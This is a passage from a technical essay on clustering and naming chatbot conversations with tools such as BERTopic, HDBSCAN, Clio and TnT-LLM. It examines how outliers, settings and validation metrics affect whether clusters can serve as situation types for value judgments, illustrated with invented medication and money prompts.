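$$W_{t,c}=tf_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{tf_t}\right)$$

The first factor is the number of times the term occurs in the cluster. In the second, *tf*ₜ is the number of times the term occurs across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose *A* is 1,000. In a cluster about medication, "my" occurs 60 times, out of 200 across all clusters, and "pills" occurs 40 times, out of 50. With natural logarithms, "my" scores 60 × ln 6, or about 108, and "pills" scores 40 × ln 21, or about 122. "Pills" ranks higher because it is more specific to the cluster.

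The word "refuses" scores only 37, even though eight of its ten occurrences are in this cluster and it may matter most to how an assistant should answer. Analysts also tend to remove common words before scoring, and standard English lists of these words include "should" and "must". The resulting keywords show a cluster's topic better than they show what its users are trying to decide.

### Prompts that fit nowhere

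HDBSCAN can leave a large part of a collection unassigned. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic*, found 29 topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded about 24,000 prompts as outliers. They had also tried k-means, but rejected it partly because it often forced prompts into clusters that didn't fit. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that BERTopic left out an average of 19% of documents across four standard text collections (range 9% to 28%). The share can be much higher for tweets. In *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025), even the best configuration left about 73% of them without a topic.

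Suppose 12 people in a sample of 50,000 have secretly stopped taking antidepressants, like the user in P3. With a minimum cluster size of 20, their prompts can't form their own cluster. K-means would assign them to a larger one, perhaps about side effects. A panel judging that cluster would almost certainly see an ordinary question about side effects, and the assistant would then apply the panel's judgment to people at risk from sudden withdrawal. HDBSCAN might also put the 12 prompts in a larger cluster, or it might label them as noise, in which case a developer can at least see that no judgment covers them.

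Analysts lose this advantage if they discard the noise or reassign it without keeping a record. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang clustered about 52,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with a minimum cluster size of 20, then moved the outliers into clusters. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN left 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts unclustered, and the researchers assigned each of these to the nearest topic centre. *Evaluating BERTopic on Open-Ended Data* (2025) reassigned most of the outliers among Belgian Dutch accounts of daily life, reducing their share from 59% to 7.56%.

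Reassigning noise prompts to their nearest cluster is useful because an assistant has to answer every prompt, including the odd ones. But the clusters then contain prompts that don't fit them well, as k-means clusters do. Recording both the nearest cluster and the noise label takes almost no extra work, and it lets the assistant give less weight to the judgment attached to the cluster for those prompts.

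Someone still has to look through the noise, which contains serious prompts as well as gibberish and harmless oddities. If 50 of 24,000 outliers were serious, a random sample of 500 would contain about one of them. A more efficient approach would be to have a language model flag outliers in which someone could come to harm, or to cluster the outliers again with a smaller minimum cluster size. With k-means, an analyst can check the prompts furthest from their centres, but this check would miss a prompt like P7, which shares most of its neighbours' words and differs from them in one important fact.

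Rare groups can also disappear after clustering. BERTopic can reduce topics to a chosen number by repeatedly merging the least common topic into the one most similar to it, so the rarest situations are merged first. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, which protects users' privacy but also keeps rare situations from reaching the people who make the judgments.

### How the settings change the groups

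Tang and colleagues compared two embedding models on 10,000 prompts. The older model grouped prompts about AI into a large programming category, while the newer model put them in their own category. Tang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model depends on human preference. For value judgments, that preference should depend on whether prompts about AI need different treatment from prompts about programming, and the embeddings can't show whether they do.

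The number of neighbours, *n*, affects how much local detail UMAP preserves. In the example of the 12 prompts from people who stopped taking antidepressants, each prompt has only 11 others like it. With *n* = 10, all its neighbours could be from the same situation, but with *n* = 50 at least 39 must come from other situations, and UMAP will pull the 12 prompts toward them.

HDBSCAN's settings can matter just as much. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines claims that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, applied HDBSCAN to 12 topics. The main settings produced between 6 and 17 clusters per topic, but for two of the topics, some coarser settings produced two or fewer. BERTopic may not produce the number of topics requested. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of 270,929 Reddit documents, requested every number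 from 10 to 15. Five of the six runs produced the same six clusters. The run set to 12 did produce 12, but it left 14,015 documents as outliers, compared with 3,956 in the other runs.

An analyst who searches many combinations of settings automatically must still decide what counts as a good result. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, tried 32 combinations on 17,053 quotations and then another 360 in the most promising ranges. Its score penalised a high share of outliers and any result with fewer than 8 or more than 80 topics. These preferences are reasonable for a readable analysis, but the score would penalise the hundreds of small topics that a developer looking for rare dangers might want.

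Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can also move many texts to different groups. *Organizational Structure and the Research of U.S. Library and Information Science Schools* (2026) compared its 15 research themes with those from other seeds and found an average adjusted Rand index of 0.73, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Changing the number of UMAP dimensions gave averages between 0.70 and 0.75, so it mattered no more than the seed. The four least stable themes reappeared in only 26% to 71% of the other runs. A map of the embeddings may not show such changes, because the clusters can change while the overall layout looks much the same (*ibUMAP*, 2026).

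*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) contrasts BERTopic with k-means, which it treats as deterministic, and presents the choice as a trade-off between better clusters and repeatable ones. But k-means is repeatable only if the starting centres are fixed, as the two starts for the eight prompts showed. Fixing the seed makes either method repeatable but doesn't make its groups more reliable. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) used a more informative procedure. Researchers reran each of the ten best-scoring configurations with six seeds and favoured one that scored well and varied little. For value judgments, it would also help to record which prompts change groups between runs, because a group's judgment is least secure for those prompts.

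### Intent clustering with language models

Researchers have recently added language models to the clustering process. Much of this work is on intent clustering, which sorts short messages by what the user wants, often for customer service. The benchmarks come with correct labels, so researchers can measure accuracy by matching each cluster to one label so that as many texts as possible agree, then counting those texts.

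*LUMI* (Lin, Hasibi and Verberne, 2025) uses a language model to write a short label for each text, with the text's ten nearest neighbours as context. The model then picks any other labels that fit from ten nearby texts with different labels. LUMI averages the embeddings of a text's labels, then averages the result with the text's own embedding. Next, it blends each text's embedding with those of texts that share its labels, weighting each pair by the number of labels they share divided by the number of distinct labels they have between them. K-means then clusters the resulting embeddings.

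*LEDGER* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) addresses the problem that embeddings don't contain the criterion for grouping. Two requests about the same bank card belong together if texts are grouped by topic, but may not if they are grouped by intent. LEDGER retrieves the 60 nearest neighbours of each text, and a language model scores each pair from 0 to 1 for whether they share a category under a criterion written in plain language. Pairs that score at least 0.4 become links in a graph. A neural network then learns new embeddings that fit the scores and draw on linked texts, including some that are several links away.

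The table gives accuracy in percent, and all results use the same small embedding model, MiniLM. The k-means column comes from Wang and Zhou. The two methods used different language models, so the differences in their accuracy don't reflect the methods alone.

| Dataset | Texts | Groups | K-means alone | LUMI | LEDGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank77 (banking intents) | 3,080 | 77 | 61.6 | 64.5 | 73.1 |
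| CLINC150 (intents) | 4,500 | 150 | 72.7 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| MTOP (intents) | 4,386 | 102 | 29.8 | 49.1 | 45.0 |
| MASSIVE (intents) | 2,974 | 59 | 53.6 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| MASSIVE (scenarios) | 2,974 | 18 | 57.6 | not tested | 72.9 |

The last two rows use the same texts with two sets of labels, and LEDGER improves on k-means by 14 to 15 points for both. This is encouraging for grouping prompts by something other than topic. The wording of the criterion also matters. Describing the setting of the texts and adding one sentence on what a category corresponds to raised LEDGER's average accuracy across seven datasets from 67.1% to 70.7%, but an even more explicit version lowered it by 1.5 points.

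LUMI did worst relative to earlier methods on Bank77, where the differences between intents are finest. One customer wrote that the money had disappeared after a card top-up, and another wrote that a top-up from that morning hadn't arrived. The correct labels are "automatic top up" and "pending top up", but the language model labelled both "card top up issue". A model that misses distinctions like this may also miss the difference between a father who refuses his pills and one whose doctor has approved hiding them.

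These accuracy figures are also higher than a developer should expect in practice. Both papers used k-means with the correct number of groups, which nobody knows in advance for value judgments. LEDGER's language model compares each text only with its nearest neighbours. In a collection of a million conversations, the 60 nearest neighbours of P1 would probably all be about giving medicine to relatives, so the model would never compare P1 with P2. The graph could then connect them only through a chain of accepted links from texts about medicine to texts about money.

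Even perfect intent clustering would leave P1 and P7 together, because both users want to put crushed pills in their father's food.

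## Naming clusters and building a hierarchy with language models

A clustering algorithm produces numbered groups of conversations without describing their contents. Nobody can read enough prompts to describe a thousand groups, so analysts have a language model name each one and arrange the names under broader headings. Many people who use the results see only these names, so a panel asked to make a value judgment about a group will picture whatever its name suggests.

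### How Clio names a cluster

In Clio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each cluster. It receives a random sample of 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to the cluster's centre. It writes a two-sentence description, then a name of at most ten words. If the summaries record users' requests, the name must be an instruction, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". Names should also be specific, such as "Assist with high school math homework" rather than "Help with homework".

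The outside summaries help the model avoid names that fit neighbouring clusters equally well. Suppose a cluster is about giving medicine to relatives, and nearby clusters are about doses and side effects. Given only the inside summaries, the model might write "Answer questions about medication", which is accurate but fits all of these clusters. Given the outside summaries too, it is more likely to mention the relatives.

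This contrast helps only with differences between clusters. P1 (a father refuses his pills) and P7 (a doctor has told the family to crush the pills of a father with dementia) are probably in the same cluster. The model could call it "Advise on giving crushed pills to a parent", which fits both prompts and distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The comparison gives the model no reason to mention the refusal or the doctor's instruction.

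Naming 1,000 clusters probably costs more than the $3.75 that Tamkin and colleagues estimated. They allowed 1,000 input tokens per cluster, but 100 summaries at their assumed length of 100 tokens add up to 10,000 tokens. The input would then cost about $30 instead of $3, which is still less than the $45 for extracting the summaries.

### How Clio builds a hierarchy

Clio's hierarchy builder starts with the named clusters and works upward:

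1. **Embed.** The software embeds each cluster's name and description.
2. **Form neighbourhoods.** K-means groups these embeddings into neighbourhoods that average 40 clusters, because the full list might not fit in one prompt.
3. **Propose.** Claude suggests broader categories for each neighbourhood. It also sees the nearest clusters outside, which helps it handle themes that cross a border.
4. **Remove duplicates.** Claude merges similar suggestions from different neighbourhoods.
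5. **Assign.** Claude puts each cluster in the category that fits best, and must choose one even if several fit. The software shuffles the list of categories so that their order doesn't bias the choice.
6. **Rename.** Claude writes a new name and description for each category, based on the clusters now in it.
7. **Repeat.** The software treats the new categories as clusters and starts again, until the top level is small enough.

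With *L* levels, the target number of categories changes by the same factor at each step up:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

For a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 base clusters and 10 top categories, each level should be (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, times the size of the one below, so the middle level should have about 100 categories. The first pass would use about 25 neighbourhoods of clusters, with around four categories from each. These numbers are targets, and the prompts let Claude return between 0.5 and 1.5 times the requested number.

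Tamkin and colleagues trace several WildChat conversations through the hierarchy. In one, a user asked for everyday concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put this conversation in a base cluster about the deepest questions of life and reality. That cluster was part of a middle-level category for philosophy in general, which was part of the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

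Another user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. That conversation was grouped first under language model development, then under machine learning, and finally in the same top category as the philosophy question. Names don't always become broader at higher levels. For a request about a character in the game Minecraft, the first cluster and the top category were both named "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

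The prompts used to build the hierarchy also tell Claude that the purpose is safety monitoring and that it should slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This suits Anthropic's safety team, but a developer looking for situation types would need to rewrite the instruction.

### Writing the categories first

Other methods have the model write the categories before anyone sorts the texts. Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, describe one that Microsoft developed:

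1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sample, in about 20 words, with a stated purpose such as identifying what users want.
2. It reads a first batch of 200 summaries and drafts a list of categories, each with a name and description.
3. It checks the list against another batch, notes any problems and revises the list. It repeats this for a set number of batches.
4. A final prompt has it review the quality and format of the list.
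5. A model labels a larger sample using the finished categories, and these labels train a small classifier that can cheaply sort the whole collection.

The procedure can also build a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues applied it recursively to 182,330 WildChat conversations and got 28 topics and 455 subtopics.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on conversations with Bing Copilot, asking for 10 categories of user intent and, separately, 25 subject areas. Fewer than 0.5% of the test conversations fell into "Other". They compared the method with running k-means on embeddings and having a language model name the clusters. Some of the k-means versions produced accurate subject labels but failed to capture what users wanted. They think this is because embeddings already contain the subject, while recognising intent takes more reasoning.

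This comparison was somewhat unfair to clustering because the embeddings came from the conversations themselves. The model summarised the conversations only afterwards, to name the clusters. Clio embeds summaries written to answer a question about the user's request, so it might have done better on intent.

People also found intent harder to label than subject. Their agreement was 0.55 on a conversation's main intent and 0.62 on its subject (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although there were fewer intents to choose from. One of the small classifiers matched the human choice of intent 65.8% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 at 65.5%. A cheap classifier can therefore replace GPT-4 here, but both disagreed with people on about a third of conversations. Wan and colleagues had removed harmful and inappropriate conversations at the start, so their categories may not cover such requests.

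*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) builds its list of topics one document at a time. GPT-4 starts with two topics written by a person. For each document in a sample, it either picks an existing topic or adds a new one with a label and a one-sentence description. Software then finds pairs of topics with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and GPT-4 merges those that mean nearly the same thing. The software then drops topics that came up too rarely. Finally, a cheaper model assigns topics to the remaining documents and quotes the words that support each choice.

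The quotations would help a reviewer check situation types. If the model quoted "won't take his blood pressure pills" for P1 and "his doctor told us" for P7, the reviewer could see that one label covered two different situations.

On Wikipedia articles, TopicGPT's topics matched human categories with a purity score of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for BERTopic and 0.64 for LDA, an older topic model. The human categories were subjects, so these scores show only that TopicGPT is good at finding topics. Its list of topics also depends on the order of the documents, which should not matter. A sample of bills from the US Congress produced 79 topics before merging in one order and 118 in another. Merging and dropping topics cut the 79 to 24 and left purity at 0.57, but removed "Culture", which covered only 23 of 32,661 bills.

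A method that writes categories from a sample can easily miss rare situations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 21% chance of including any of the 12 people in 50,000 who had secretly stopped taking antidepressants. But if a developer already knows about the risk and writes a category for it, a model can check every conversation against the description, however few match. K-means cannot search for a group that someone has described.

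Both approaches remain in use. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain* (2026), a study of software engineering research, uses TnT-LLM and CLIMB as baselines. CLIMB is a newer method that clusters job postings and then names the groups.

### Closeness or a written definition

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) compares several ways to decide which category a text belongs to. Taxi is a system for analysing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It sorts the individual steps that agents take, but the same options exist for prompts. One option is to match a regular expression, which is a text pattern such as the wording of an error message. Another is to use a decision model, which picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability. A decision model is cheaper to run than an ordinary language model because it doesn't generate any text.

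| Method | Cost per step | After changing the categories | Coverage | Basis of a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap to update | Full | Closeness |
| Regular expression | None | Cheap to update | Partial | Wording |
| Decision model | Medium | Rerun the model | Full | Written definition |
| Generative language model | High | Rerun the model | Full | Written definition |

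Embedding-based clustering assigns each text to the cluster with the nearest centre, so naming the cluster afterwards doesn't change which texts belong to it. If a language model assigns texts using written category definitions instead, rewording a definition can move texts between categories, so the model has to classify the texts again.

In return for the extra cost, developers can change which prompts belong to a category by editing its definition, which matters for value judgments. If a panel decides that a category about hiding medicine should exclude cases where a doctor has approved it, a developer can add that to the definition, and a capable model should then move P7 elsewhere. Adding the same words to the name of a k-means cluster would not move P7.

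"Full" coverage also means different things for the two approaches. K-means assigns every text to a cluster, however badly it fits. Taxi's decision model considers every step but can answer "None of these". If it does, or if it has low confidence in its choice, the software leaves the step in the parent category. Like HDBSCAN's noise label, this would show a developer which prompts no judgment covers yet.

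Dar also sorted 87,140 steps taken by four agents that were checking security warnings in code. Regular expressions separated the steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. K-means, applied to the steps for each tool, separated them by what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects. Wan and colleagues similarly found that embeddings were better at picking up the subject of chatbot conversations.

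Regular expressions worked well because agents repeat the same phrases and tool names. Users vary their wording, so a pattern that finds "won't take" would miss "refuses" and the Spanish wording of P8. Definitions work better with varied wording, but Dar still calls this part of Taxi experimental because nobody has tested it end to end.

### What a name can hide

Clio prompts a model for a name that reflects most of the summaries, so an accurate name can still leave out a minority. Reviewers judged nearly all of Clio's names accurate, but this doesn't rule out such omissions. The minority may also be missing from the 50 summaries the model receives from inside the cluster. If 2% of the conversations in a large cluster involve someone refusing treatment, there is a 36% chance that none of them will be among those 50.

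One of Clio's WildChat clusters is named "Ethics and social behavior analysis". Tamkin and colleagues say it contains discussions of moral dilemmas and analysis of social institutions. In the conversation they reproduce from it, the user asks for a logical answer to "why life is not nothing but a cruel joke", then asks what meaning there would be in a world without life. This may have been a philosophical exercise, or the user may have been in despair. A panel that saw only the cluster's name would probably ask for balanced discussion of ethical views, and would have no reason to consider whether the assistant should ask how the user is feeling.

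If a cluster's name omits a detail, later steps are unlikely to recover it, because Clio's hierarchy builder works only with names and descriptions. For privacy, most of Anthropic's staff also see nothing more detailed. If the summary of P1 omits the refusal, the cluster's name will probably be about giving medicine to parents, and the category above it might be about family health. Both labels would be accurate, but the panel would judge how an assistant should discuss family health.

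Dar's instructions for naming clusters address part of this problem. An AI agent reads examples from the centre of each cluster, from its edge and from a varied selection, because those at the edge often show that a cluster is a mixture. The agent then reviews all the names together to make sure they contrast. A panel could see examples chosen in the same way, or invented equivalents if the originals are private. The panel would also need some examples chosen at random, since P1 and P7 may both lie near the centre.

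A more basic problem is that broad parent categories group together requests that need different guidance. In Tamkin and colleagues' cost example, ten top-level categories hold 100,000 conversations, an average of 10,000 each. Almost any advice on how to "explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" would apply to most other requests too. In a test on invented conversations, Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Tamkin and colleagues concede that this is technically correct but mixes different things. A panel might want the assistant to present several sides of a territorial dispute, but that guidance would not suit a request for help repairing a router.

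### Categories in published usage studies

A developer could save work by borrowing categories from a published study of chatbot use. The main studies sort conversations by topic, task or the kind of output users want, which suits their aim of measuring what people use AI for.

OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorts messages into seven broad topics, according to a summary from Harvard. The four-country study of the same name applied OpenAI's more detailed list of 24 categories and ran BERTopic on the same conversations, because the two methods reveal different things.

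OpenAI's researchers also sort messages into Asking (requests for information or advice), Doing (requests for an output such as text or code) and Expressing (messages with little or no economic content). By July 2025, Asking made up 52% of messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes decision support as a key way ChatGPT creates value, but the Asking label doesn't show what the user is deciding. All eight invented prompts would count as Asking. Grouping them into one situation type would keep together the 7 pairs that belong together but wrongly merge the other 21.

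Anthropic's first large study, which used Clio, organised a million conversations by task. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with more than 10% of conversations. Anthropic's later Economic Index reports use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of work, as do several studies from 2025 and 2026 that Counts and colleagues list. Counts and colleagues matched Copilot conversations to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. Categories like these show which jobs AI is affecting but, like topics, they can group very different situations together. A carer who hides pills from a patient who has refused them is doing the same kind of work as a carer who follows an agreed treatment plan.

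Counts and colleagues also built a separate list of user intents by combining categories that TnT-LLM had produced from WildChat with others from Microsoft's product managers. They included the managers' categories to make the list relevant to Copilot. Information inquiry and content refinement accounted for almost 60% of prompts. A developer who needs situation types could combine categories in the same way, but get the additional ones from people who regularly face conflicts of values, such as nurses and social workers.

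## Checking that clusters are coherent and reproducible

A language model can write a clear name for a cluster whose members have little in common, so analysts also need to check the clusters themselves. They can measure how close together the members are, compare the clusters with known labels or with the clusters from a second run, or have people read a sample of the members. These checks can expose a badly made cluster, but they don't usually test whether a cluster's members call for the same value judgment.

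### Distances within and between clusters

The silhouette score compares each item's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest one. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, which presents a Google system for sorting conversations without embeddings, define it for item *i* as

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

Here *aᵢ* is the average distance from *i* to the other members of its cluster, and *bᵢ* is the lowest average distance from *i* to the members of any other cluster. A negative score means the item is closer, on average, to another cluster than to its own. The score for a whole partition is the average over all items.

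In the two-dimensional example used for k-means, P1 (a father refuses his pills) is on average 2.24 from the other four medicine prompts and 6.48 from the three money prompts, so it scores 0.65 in the partition by topic. The average over all eight prompts is 0.49 for that partition and −0.12 for the partition by decision, so an analyst who relied on this score would choose the partition by topic. P7 (a doctor has told the family to crush the pills) has the second-highest score in the partition by topic, 0.61, because it is so close to P1. In the partition by decision it scores −0.56, the lowest of the eight.

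Measures like the silhouette score depend on the assumption that distance between embeddings reflects the analyst's goal, as Cohen and colleagues point out. These measures are also biased towards methods that cluster on the same embeddings. A low score is hard to interpret because conversation types blend into one another, and even useful clusters may have no gaps between them. The silhouette score is more helpful for finding individual prompts near the border between clusters, which have scores close to zero.

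### Agreement with known labels

If someone has already sorted the prompts, an analyst can measure how closely the clusters match that sorting. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{A-E}{M-E}$$

*A* is the number of pairs that both partitions keep together, *E* is the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and *M* is the average number of pairs that a partition keeps together. For the eight prompts, the partition by topic keeps 13 of the 28 pairs together and the partition by decision keeps 7. They share 2 of these pairs, which is *A*. *E* is 13 × 7/28, or 3.25, and *M* is 10, so the index is −0.19, slightly worse than chance.

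The index treats the two partitions symmetrically, so it doesn't distinguish merging errors from splitting errors. The V-measure, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, introduced, has a separate component for each. Let *H*(*L*) be the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain a random prompt's label is, and let *H*(*L*|*C*) be the uncertainty that remains after learning its cluster. Homogeneity, *h*, falls when clusters mix labels, and completeness, *c*, falls when prompts with the same label are in different clusters:

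$$h=1-\frac{H(L\mid C)}{H(L)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(C\mid L)}{H(C)},\qquad V_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta)\,h\,c}{\beta h+c}$$

With *β* = 1, V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, and it equals the normalised mutual information that Cohen and colleagues use. A *β* below 1 gives more weight to homogeneity, which suits situation types because wrongly merged types are harder to repair than wrongly split ones.

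The table treats the partition by decision as correct and uses *β* = 1.

| Partition | Silhouette | Adjusted Rand index | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | 0.49 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| By decision | −0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Every prompt alone | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0.68 |

The last row shows a weakness of the V-measure. A partition that puts every prompt in its own cluster scores 0.68, even though it keeps no similar prompts together. An analyst should therefore compare V-measures only between partitions with similar numbers of clusters, or report the adjusted Rand index as well.

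Both measures depend on having suitable labels. Cohen and colleagues give the example of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, where a method that correctly sorted the reviews by genre would score poorly.

### Repeating the clustering

Analysts can check reproducibility without labels. A new seed changes only the algorithm's random choices, while resampling also changes the prompts. An analyst could draw two random 80% samples of the collection, cluster each one, and calculate the adjusted Rand index on the prompts that appear in both, about 64% of the collection. Repeating this many times shows how much the clusters depend on which prompts were sampled.

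Von Luxburg and Ben-David argue in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering* that clusters should reveal structure in the underlying data rather than accidents of sampling, and that they should become more reliable as the sample grows. If clusters from different samples still agree poorly even with a lot of data, their borders are probably arbitrary, and a developer should be wary of using them to decide how the assistant responds.

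High agreement is less informative, because resampling can't correct the embedding. If an analyst leaves out any one of the eight prompts, the best two-cluster k-means result still divides the other seven by topic. The partition is completely stable under this test, but it groups P1 with P7 whenever both are present, because the embedding places them close together every time.

### Clio's manual review

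Clio has the best-documented validation for chat data. Tamkin and colleagues had people review 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, 100 from random conversations and 83 from conversations that safety staff or their software had flagged. The reviewers judged whether each cluster's title was accurate and which conversations didn't belong under it.

Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones. Most of the inaccurate titles for flagged conversations were too general about the type of harm. Reviewers read an average of 32 conversations per cluster and found that 3% of them, or about one per cluster, did not clearly belong. Many of these errors were subtle. For example, a request to analyse a stock might be placed in a cluster about business case studies. The reviewers also checked 1,094 assignments at the higher levels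 of the hierarchy, where 97% of titles were accurate.

These are strong results for a system that sorts conversations by task. But the reviewers compared each conversation with its cluster's title, so a 3% error rate is only as meaningful as the titles. A careful reviewer would accept both P1 and P7 under "Advise on giving crushed pills to a parent". Reading one cluster at a time also reveals little about splitting errors, because nobody reading that cluster would notice that P2 (a sister spends her savings on a psychic) was missing.

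In another part of the review, people and Claude each rated 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for potential harm, a task closer to a value judgment. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. A developer could use such ratings to look for mixed clusters, since a wide range of harm within one cluster suggests that its members may need different answers. Similar ratings within a cluster would not show that its members need the same answer, because equally risky requests can still call for different responses.

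### Clio's tests on invented conversations

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on conversations with known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, including "financial planning and investment" and "theological and philosophical questions". Claude divided these into subcategories, wrote prompts for each in varied lengths, tones and languages, and continued the conversations, producing 19,476 in total. A second set had 19,488 conversations in 18 categories of concerning content, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures.

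In the main test, Clio summarised the conversations and formed its base clusters without help. The researchers then gave it the original list of categories, and it assigned each cluster to the best-fitting one. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages. Accuracy for concerning content was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this lower figure is partly due to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the invented conversations. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

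Supplying the categories made the task much easier, because Clio only had to choose from a list known to be correct. Someone looking for situation types has no such list. When Clio had to create its own categories, Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with the original topics but gave no overall accuracy figure. Most of the groups were sensible. For example, software questions mostly went to software development, and most requests for help with academic cheating went to a category about cheating and avoiding detection. Most book discussions went to a literary category or one for global politics, culture and society. The category that mixed geopolitics with technology troubleshooting also came from this test.

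Even the 94% is evidence only that Clio can recover topics, because the researchers defined the correct answers as topics. A health category would probably include both P1 and P7, which would count as a success. P2 would belong under financial planning, so grouping it with P1 would count as an error, even though both users want to override a relative's wishes. The score could therefore fall as the groups became better suited to value judgments.

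### People and models as judges

Language models can now do some of the reviewing. In one test used by Cohen and colleagues, a model reads five summaries from one cluster and one from another, and has to find the odd one out. In a second test, it matches summaries to the right cluster description. CALLIOPE and Urania, the earlier system based on Clio, did about equally well on the first test when both had formal privacy protections, so CALLIOPE's groups were no easier to recognise. CALLIOPE did much better on the second test because its descriptions were more accurate.

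The odd-one-out test is usually too easy to show whether a cluster is a good situation type. A judge who saw five prompts about medicating relatives and a question about compound interest (P6) would pick P6 at once, even if the other five included both P1 and P7. Taking the odd prompt from a neighbouring cluster would make the test harder, but judges may also agree less. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, asked philosophy students to judge topics found in philosophy of science articles. Agreement beyond chance was 0.69 when students looked for a word that didn't fit a topic, but 0.27 when they had to say whether a set of words came from one topic or two similar ones.

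Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, base their test on how researchers use topics in practice. It has three steps:

1. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic or cluster, and writes a label for the category.
2. The annotator rates how well each of seven other documents fits that label, from 1 to 5.
3. The annotator ranks those seven documents by how well they represent the category.

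A good topic model should give high scores to the documents that people think fit a topic best. Hoyle and colleagues had people judge how well Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills fit topics, then gave language models the same task. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a single human annotator when judging individual documents. Both they and individual people were less reliable at ranking whole topics by quality. A common automatic measure, which scores a topic by how often its top words occur together, had almost no relationship with the human results.

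A model that substitutes for one annotator cannot show how much a group of people would disagree, as Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge. In their study, low agreement often meant that a topic was too broad or contained several themes. Disagreement could reveal the same problems in a situation type, so a developer shouldn't replace a panel of annotators with one model's rating.

*Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that a model's coherence ratings did not capture differences in how people interpreted topics, or help assess whether the topics were useful for exploring a collection. In *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), two measures that relied on language models correlated with each other at only 0.51 to 0.68 across three collections, so the choice of measure could change which topic model looked best.

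Analysts also need to check any facets they use for grouping. Shao, Zhao and colleagues studied 249,834 Claude conversations in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). To check their facets, they labelled ten public conversations by hand for each one. A model agreed with 56% of their labels at first. They then revised its instructions until it agreed with all of them, but this was on the same conversations. A model that is right 80% of the time would have an 11% chance of labelling ten new conversations perfectly, and a much higher chance if its instructions had been tuned to those ten. Labelling another 50 or so conversations after the last revision would give a fairer estimate of accuracy and wouldn't take much work.

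### Quality depends on purpose

BERTopic's results show how much a method's ranking can depend on the test. In Prouteau and colleagues' study, it ranked first of six methods when people looked for the word that didn't belong in a topic's keyword list. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, it ranked last of three when people judged which documents fitted a topic. The studies used different collections, which may explain part of the difference, but they also measured different things. Someone who needs readable keywords could reasonably choose a different method from someone who needs correctly sorted documents.

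von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can properly evaluate a clustering method without knowing why the user wants clusters and what they will do with them. They reject the idea of a single best algorithm for all subjects, and propose a taxonomy of clustering problems so that researchers can develop suitable tests for each kind of use. Electricity meters provide a simple example. As *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) explains, some researchers who group meter readings judge the groups by how much they reduce errors in later forecasts. The same work points out that many uses have no goal that translates so easily into a number.

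The same value judgment should hold for every prompt in a situation type. People can test this, but none of the checks above collects the judgments needed to do so.

Clio's clusters are well suited to measuring what people use Claude for. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched whole clusters to occupational tasks and found shares of use across occupations similar to those from matching each conversation separately. These percentages can be accurate even when individual conversations are in the wrong cluster, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If ten users like the one in P1 were swapped with ten like the one in P7, both clusters would stay the same size, but all twenty users would get answers meant for the other cluster.

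## Does topic mark the differences that matter for value judgments?

Most of the clusters described so far group prompts by subject, and the usual checks give higher scores to clusters that do. These clusters could still serve as situation types if two prompts called for the same value judgment exactly when they shared a subject.

### The case for topic

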